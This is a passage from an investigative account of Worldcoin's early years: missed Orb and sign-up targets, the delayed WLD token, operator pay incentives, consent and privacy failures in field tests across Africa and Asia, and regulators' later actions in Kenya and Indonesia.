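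The company first fell short on Orb production. About 100,000 people signed up between the launch and early December, still roughly 500 per Orb per week. But the number of Orbs stayed at 30, when the company had planned to be producing thousands by then. Sign-ups through 2022 averaged about 13,000 a week, slightly fewer than in the month before the launch. Blania had said in October 2021 that he already had a manufacturer, but in March 2023 The Block reported a new deal with the contract manufacturer Jabil to increase production.

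Biometric Update reported an average of over 40,000 sign-ups a week in June 2023, or about 200 for each of the roughly 200 Orbs. The plan had called for 35 million a week, 875 times as many, from 250 times as many Orbs. Each Orb therefore averaged less than a third of the planned sign-ups.

The slower rate alone would not have put the forecast out of reach. At 200 sign-ups per Orb per week, adding 4,000 Orbs a month would still have reached a billion people in almost exactly two years. By contrast, 200 Orbs working at the full 700 a week would need about 137 years. This comparison favours the company because it assumes that the rate would hold however many Orbs there were. Operators with thirty Orbs can move to a new campus or market every week, but operators with tens of thousands would soon be competing for the same people. At the ratio of October 2021, 50,000 Orbs would also have required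 more than 40,000 operators.

It is unclear how the company would have paid for all this. At the prototype price, 50,000 Orbs would cost $250 million, ten times what it had announced raising. The price was supposed to fall, but an Orb still cost thousands of dollars in December 2023, according to *The Sam Altman–backed crypto project Worldcoin announces plans for decentralization* (Schwartz, 2023). Operators normally earned $3 per sign-up in tether, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, so a billion sign-ups would cost $3 billion at that rate. The company could have paid them in WLD instead, but only once WLD existed and had value.

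More modest targets slipped too. Worldcoin at one point hoped for 20 to 30 million sign-ups by the end of 2022, according to The Block, but it had about one million. At the token's launch, Tiago Sada, the head of product, expected around 1,500 Orbs by the end of 2023. Protos' *World Network is still 988 million sign-ups short* (2025) counted 1,510 active Orbs and 11.64 million verified people about 15 months after that deadline. *World Foundation Closes $65 Million in WLD Token Sales Through OTC Transactions*, from the investment website Value the Markets, put the totals at 948 active Orbs and nearly 18 million people in March 2026.

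### The postponed token and the Worldcoin Foundation

In October 2021, Tech Newsday reported that the token would debut early the following year. On 28 January 2022, Shravan Nageswaran, the head of growth, told operators that the company had postponed the launch again. The delay would let it put more Orbs into use, open-source part of its technology and stop storing biometric data. By that spring, operators were hearing that the launch would be "later this year", and by December it was planned for 2023. The token launched on 24 July 2023, about a year and a half late.

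The shortage of Orbs is a believable reason, since 30 were too few to launch a currency meant for everyone on Earth. The reason about biometric data is harder to reconcile with the company's statement at the launch that it did not need to store eye images. BuzzFeed's account of the notice mentions neither regulators nor the crypto market, though both may have mattered later. Schwartz reported that Worldcoin kept the token out of the United States because it feared the Securities and Exchange Commission, and bitcoin fell from over $67,000 to under $30,000 before the token came out.

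The company had not committed to a date for issuing WLD, and its contract with operators gave "no warranty" that it ever would. People who signed up in these years were therefore promised tokens that the company had reserved the right not to issue.

The token's purpose also changed during the wait. Sven Seuken, Worldcoin's head of economics, said in late 2022 that the company was positioning it as a governance token, which gives holders votes on how the project is run. That made it more like a share in the identity system than money for everyday payments. Recruiters in Bangalore were still describing it as a cheap way to send money abroad. Seuken admitted the company needed to update its message, but said that World ID would be "a really hard sell" to new users.

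The project created the Worldcoin Foundation in 2022 as its nonprofit steward, to be governed by vote. The company had reserved tokens for such a body a year earlier. In July 2023 the foundation announced from the Cayman Islands that its subsidiary, World Assets Ltd., had minted and released WLD, the token that the for-profit company had promised people.

In practice, the Foundation was not very separate from Tools for Humanity. According to Schwartz, two of the Foundation's three directors had been early employees of the company, and its website did not name the third. Remco Bloemen, the Foundation's head of protocol, had also come from the company. At the end of 2023 Tools for Humanity was still the only manufacturer of Orbs, so the Foundation could not add new users without the company's machines.

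## The field tests, as recorded by reporters, operators and users

Most of what the public knows about the early sign-ups comes from two investigations published a day apart. One, by Richard Nieva and Aman Sethi, appeared in BuzzFeed News on 5 April 2022. They interviewed eight current and former Orb operators in Africa, Asia and Europe, and read operator contracts, confidential presentations, marketing guidelines and more than 100 screenshots of discussions between operators and Worldcoin executives. The operators spoke anonymously because they feared the company and their local authorities.

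The other investigation came out in MIT Technology Review on 6 April. Guo and Renaldi (2022) interviewed more than 35 people in Indonesia, Kenya, Sudan, Ghana, Chile and Norway, including Worldcoin workers, people who had looked into an Orb and people recruiters had failed to persuade. They also watched a sign-up event in Indonesia, read chat groups and reviews of the wallet app, and interviewed Blania in early March. They had more testimony from users than BuzzFeed did, much of it from people who gave their names, but BuzzFeed had better documents.

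### What the operators' pay rewarded

Operators started with one Orb and could hire others to work under them. They usually earned $3 per sign-up and $6 for each one above the weekly target, typically 500, according to BuzzFeed News. Operators who fell short of 500 two weeks in a row had to return the Orb, and those who exceeded 700 two weeks in a row could get a second.

In March 2022 the company changed the terms in some markets. New users could claim 2.50 WLD a week for ten weeks instead of getting a voucher for the full amount. The operator earned $5.30 for each user who claimed at least three times and $0.60 for each user who didn't. If a share p of users claimed at least three times, the operator averaged 0.60 + 4.70p dollars per sign-up, which matches the old $3 when p is about 51%. The table assumes a target of 500 and no bonus on top of the new rates.

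| Sign-ups in a week | Old pay | New pay if 30% return | New pay if 70% return | After two such weeks, under the target rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | $900 | $603 | $1,167 | Operator loses the Orb |
| 500 | $1,500 | $1,005 | $1,945 | Operator keeps it |
| 800 | $3,300 | $1,608 | $3,112 | Operator may get another |

The old rate paid operators for completed scans, whether or not the person being scanned understood what was happening. The threshold made some scans worth far more than $3, because an operator who had reached 480 near the end of a second bad week could lose the whole business without 20 more. Such a rule encourages operators to inflate their counts, and one admitted to repeatedly scanning about 20 friends in a single night.

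The March scheme paid operators almost nine times as much for a user who kept coming back as for one who didn't. This gave operators a reason to choose people with working phones and to help them with the app. But a user can press a button three times without knowing what happens to the photographs, so the scheme rewarded use of the app more than informed consent. Operators also earned less when users stopped coming back because of the company's own failings, such as a faulty wallet or a postponed token.

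Operators said their earnings had already fallen, and some announced a strike of several days, starting on 1 April. Some of the drop may have been temporary, since the $5.30 depended on a third weekly claim. The company replied that it was experimenting with incentives and that pay might change again, perhaps significantly.

The people who held the Orb often earned much less than $3 per sign-up. Bryan Mtembei, a recent engineering graduate in Nakuru, Kenya, told Guo and Renaldi that he had signed up 150 to 200 people at 50 shillings (about 44 cents) each, or $66 to $88 in total. Willis Okach, a student in Nairobi, got 100 shillings each for 50 people. If the operators above them received the usual $3, Mtembei got about 15% of it and Okach about 29%. Mtembei had hoped for training, but the only instruction he received was to bring in more people and earn more. The company said it gave its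 main operators a code of conduct that also bound anyone they hired.

### Promises, gifts and payments to officials

Worldcoin told operators in its marketing guidelines not to call the token a "great investment". But one operator told BuzzFeed News that a company representative had advised, "Just tell people it's free money." Kudzanayi, a 32-year-old truck driver, recalled one of the men with the Orb boasting that the token would rise by 500%.

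At first some users could take their $20 in bitcoin, which they could sell. The company ended that option in autumn 2021 and then offered only a claim on a token that did not yet exist. Kenyans who had signed up in 2021 found $132 in their accounts after the token launched in July 2023, according to Quartz. But Nieva (2023), in *山姆·奥特曼与世界币的真相和谎言*, a Chinese translation of a Forbes article, reported that faults in the app had stopped some people from claiming their tokens and that one Kenyan operator had received hundreds of complaints.

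In December 2021 Iyus Ruswandi, a furniture maker in the Indonesian village of Gunungguruh, joined a queue at an Islamic primary school because his mother had heard that a technology company was handing out social assistance. Village officials were giving out numbered tickets. Ruswandi, who traded cryptocurrency in his spare time, asked about the organisation but learned nothing useful. He wondered why a new currency would start with poor villagers, some of whom needed help setting up an email address, instead of crypto enthusiasts. The school's head told Guo and Renaldi that many people thought the government was running the event.

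Some local officials were taking money. The head said a district official had paid 2,000 rupiah, about 14 cents, for each successful scan, or roughly $24 for about 170 people. The official's superior called it money for coffee and cigarettes, a euphemism for tips to officials. Guo and Renaldi say Indonesian law forbids such tips with few exceptions. The money came from a firm co-founded by an operator whom Worldcoin had praised on its blog as a top performer. He said he did not pay villages but gave operating funds to people who helped gather a crowd. Worldcoin said it had known nothing about the payments, called them an isolated incident and opened an investigation, but suggested that most or all of them might be genuine operating expenses.

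In Sudan, where sign-ups began in March 2021, operators struggled to explain digital money to people who had no email address. They offered AirPods as prizes, and about 20,000 people signed up. Staff at an Islamic high school in West Java had agreed to a workshop on cryptocurrency, but Guo and Renaldi report that the company's representatives spent the 45-minute session signing up more than a dozen students, at least one aged 15, which broke Worldcoin's terms of use.

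The company said the Sudanese and Indonesian cases were isolated and that local operators had acted independently. The operators may well have chosen the tactics, but Worldcoin set the targets and paid them for each person they signed up. The prize draw alone accounted for 20,000 people, more than 4% of everyone the Orbs had scanned by March 2022.

### Consent

Worldcoin wrote its terms, privacy policy and data consent form in English. Elias Okwara of the advocacy group Access Now told BuzzFeed News that most Kenyans speak Kiswahili. The company said that it would soon offer the privacy form in six languages, and that the operators' whole purpose was to explain to people, in their own languages, what they were consenting to. Consent therefore depended on explanations from contractors who earned less when people declined.

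Ángel Rodriguez, a security guard on the Santiago metro, remembered ticking a box to accept terms in English, which he does not understand. Earlier participants may not have been given any terms to accept. The company told Guo and Renaldi that its app and the link to the consent form only became available in late 2021, when field tests had been running for at least a year.

None of the people Guo and Renaldi interviewed recalled being told that they were test users, that the company would use pictures of their faces and 3D maps of their bodies to train its software, or that they could ask it to delete their data. The company insisted it had fully informed every user and obtained consent. It also said email addresses and phone numbers were optional, but Mtembei said nobody could sign up at his Orb without them. Students in Nairobi reported that operators had photographed their identity cards,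 though the company said it never asked users for them.

Worldcoin warned users in its consent form that its procedures might fall short of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which it claimed to follow voluntarily. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, said that the law allows no such exceptions and that the company's German subsidiary was enough to make it subject to the regulation. Worldcoin said it complied fully, had appointed a data protection officer and had dropped the warnings from its latest form, but they were still online when the article came out.

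### Failing Orbs and repeat sign-ups

One operator waited five months for an Orb that then overheated in the sun. Another told colleagues that 60% of sign-ups on their device failed, which the company called an "isolated outlier". In Sudan, an Orb could need six attempts to recognise a face, and repairs had to be done in Germany. Nieva also reports that the Orb struggled with the eyes of some Asian employees in 2021, which a former employee blamed on training images that came mainly from white and Black people. The company cited more than two million sign-ups on five continents as proof that the device worked for everyone.

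These faults slowed recruitment, but repeat sign-ups threatened the Orb's main purpose, which was to ensure that each person signed up only once. Two operators told BuzzFeed News that the same person could be signed up more than once. Blania conceded that this had "definitely" happened and said that some early prototypes had not worked properly.

The problem extended beyond prototypes. In late 2022, according to Nieva, the company discovered that operators could get a second account for someone by swapping in a different person towards the end of the scan. One source said the trick had once been common in Kenya, and another user described a colleague who had made about 100 accounts with it. The company dismissed at least three Kenyan operators and released a software fix in early 2023. Nobody outside the company knows how many false accounts these methods produced, so the sign-up totals for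 2021 and 2022 are best read as counts of accepted scans, which may exceed the number of people.

The uniqueness check could also lock out honest users. Rodriguez lost access to his account after reinstalling the app, and an operator told him to find an Orb and scan again. But a new scan would only match his earlier one, and the company confirmed that it could not restore a lost account.

The check did not protect wallets either. In mid-2021 an Indonesian businessman got into more than 200 verified users' wallets and transferred out the bitcoin. Worldcoin said this involved an early web wallet and that it had found no similar fraud since replacing it.

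### Detentions and withdrawals

Three operators told BuzzFeed News that police had detained at least two people working with the Orb in Zimbabwe, where banks are not allowed to process cryptocurrency transactions. Blania acknowledged "less than five" such incidents. Worldcoin then wrote a standard letter for operators to show officials, which said that nobody was collecting money or sending it abroad.

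By March 2022 Worldcoin had halted work in at least seven of about 20 countries, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Startup Seeking to Scan Everyone’s Eyes Is Having Trouble* (2022). The article mentions confused users and patchy smartphone access among the problems. The two April investigations, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, together name Zimbabwe, France, Ghana, Turkey and Sudan.

Worldcoin said it always carried out a legal check before entering a country, and Blania called these checks a "very big legal deep dive". In Kenya, a new law barred companies from sending biometric data abroad without approval from the data protection commissioner. Worldcoin's consent form listed the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and India as places where it processed data. Yet the commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, told BuzzFeed that her office "was not aware" that Worldcoin was collecting Kenyans'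 biometrics and transferring them abroad. The company may have taken legal advice without contacting her, but it is hard to see how it could have had the required approval.

### Blania's defence, and how common the abuses were

Fortune reported that the company has called the reports of the trials unfair. In April 2022 its general defence was that it was still testing and that before a launch "missteps are to be expected". This is a reasonable defence for an Orb that overheats, but a much weaker one for problems with consent, because the company kept the pictures whether or not the product was finished.

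Blania later made two more specific claims to CoinDesk. One was that the MIT Technology Review article had appeared before the company's Series A funding round. He was wrong, unless the translation misrepresents what he said. CryptoSlate's *Here’s why the creepy Worldcoin project raised $100 million* dates the round's end to October 2021, almost six months before the article. Blania himself had compared Worldcoin to other Series A companies in his March 2022 interview with Guo and Renaldi. Some of the conduct they described, including the Sudanese prize draw, came before the round was announced, but the queue at Gunungguruh came two months after the announcement.

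Blania also answered the charge of colonialism by claiming that more than half of users at the time came from richer countries such as Norway and Finland. Pete Howson of Northumbria University had told Guo and Renaldi that companies were imposing crypto experiments on vulnerable people who could not fight back. Worldcoin said it had chosen countries to represent the world as a whole. Of the 24 countries where it had scanned people by March 2022, 14 were developing countries, but that count does not show where most users lived. By May 2023, most of its 1.7 million users were in the Global South, according to company website figures cited in The Block's *Worldcoin developer nets $115 million fundraise led by Blockchain Capital*. The balance could have shifted in a year, so this does not refute Blania's claim, but he gave no breakdown by country, which the company could have published.

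Even if he was right, the charge would remain, because it concerns how little money it takes to persuade a poor person to give up biometric data, and how little that person can do if something goes wrong. Worldcoin also pressed people in rich countries. In Norway, operators focused on people aged 16 to 25. Nieva found that the company advised the operators to approach groups of friends, and noted in an internal report that peer pressure worked.

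The contracts and presentations are good evidence of the pay rules, which applied to many operators at once. Blania's admissions establish that repeat sign-ups and detentions happened, but neither investigation can show how common they were. Eight operators is a fair number when the company had only 25 in October 2021, but unhappy operators have more reason to talk to a reporter, and some of the eight had already left. When operators tried to write a joint letter of complaint, few would contribute, which could mean that most were content or that they were afraid of losing their Orbs.

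The failure to inform users was probably widespread. If operators had properly informed half of all participants, the chance that ten people picked at random would all say they knew nothing would be about one in a thousand. Guo and Renaldi did not pick people at random, but they heard the same thing in several countries, and the late arrival of the consent form would help to explain it. The payments to officials and the 15-year-old's scan are single cases, and could be rare or routine. Blania's private remarks suggest he did not think misconduct was confined to one or two places. According to Nieva, he said at a staff retreat in Cancún in May 2022 that operators in some places had started doing very stupid things and that this was to be expected.

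### What happened to the images

In October 2021 Blania told CoinDesk that the company did not store photographs of users' eyes anywhere. Fortune (2021) reported the same assurance, and Biometric Update reported that the company deleted the original data after turning it into a code. Six months later BuzzFeed News found that Worldcoin had kept almost half a million iris scans to train its software. Guo and Renaldi put the number of people at 450,000 and reported that the company had also stored images of their faces and bodies.

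Worldcoin had partly disclosed this. In a blog post that Guo and Renaldi quote, it said that it was storing more data during the field tests than it eventually would, and that it would delete all the biometric data from the tests once its algorithms were good enough. Blania may have been describing the finished system. But 130,000 people had already signed up when he spoke. The later number of stored scans is close to the total number of sign-ups, so it must include most of theirs, which makes his statement untrue for those people.

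Bryan Ford, who wrote one of the first papers on proof of personhood, told BuzzFeed that a central database of irises and their codes was a massive invasion of privacy. The company disputed this on the grounds that users had consented, and compared itself to Aadhaar, India's national biometric identity system. It also promised to delete the data of anyone who withdrew consent. BuzzFeed questioned how the company could find one person's images if it held them anonymously, as it said.

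The company gave no date for deleting the images. By July 2023 the Orb kept pictures only if a user agreed, and the company later removed that option, according to The Block's *Worldcoin seeks to empower users*. In May 2024 the company said it had deleted its old iris codes, according to The Block's *Worldcoin seeks to set 'new standard' in data protection*. Deleting the codes does not mean it deleted the pictures they came from, though BayLDA's 2024 deletion order may cover some of those pictures.

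Officials in two of the main test countries have since acted. Indonesia suspended the project's registration in May 2025. According to Gizmologi, a ministry official expressed concern about 500,000 sets of eye data and said the project's earlier operations had lacked oversight. Gizmologi's account does not include how many of those sets dated from 2021 and 2022.

Worldcoin had been in contact with Kenya's data protection office since April 2022, the month of the two investigations, according to Blockworks' *Worldcoin to continue working with regulators after international controversy*. That month the company told BuzzFeed that it had already carried out a "rigorous" privacy assessment. Kassait gave it until 14 July 2022 to register, but Tools for Humanity did so in April 2023, nine months late, according to JURIST's *Office of Data Protection Commissioner finds WorldCoin violated data protection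 regulations* (2023). In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled the collection of biometric data unlawful and ordered the data deleted, partly for lack of a proper privacy assessment, Nairobi Law Monthly reported.

On 20 January 2026 the Kenyan regulator confirmed that Tools for Humanity had deleted "all biometric data previously collected" from Kenyans, as quoted in EA Business Times' *Kenyan data collected by World Coin deleted, says ODPC*. That would include the images from 2021 and 2022. But Mwanaspoti's *Worldcoin deletes Kenyans’ biometric data after court order* describes the deleted data as collected in 2023, and IAPP's *Kenya orders Worldcoin to cease iris scans, preserve collected data* (2023) reports that the court's earlier order to preserve evidence covered only 19 April to 8 August of that year. The images of the first Kenyans scanned by an Orb have probably been deleted, but the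 regulator has not specifically said so.
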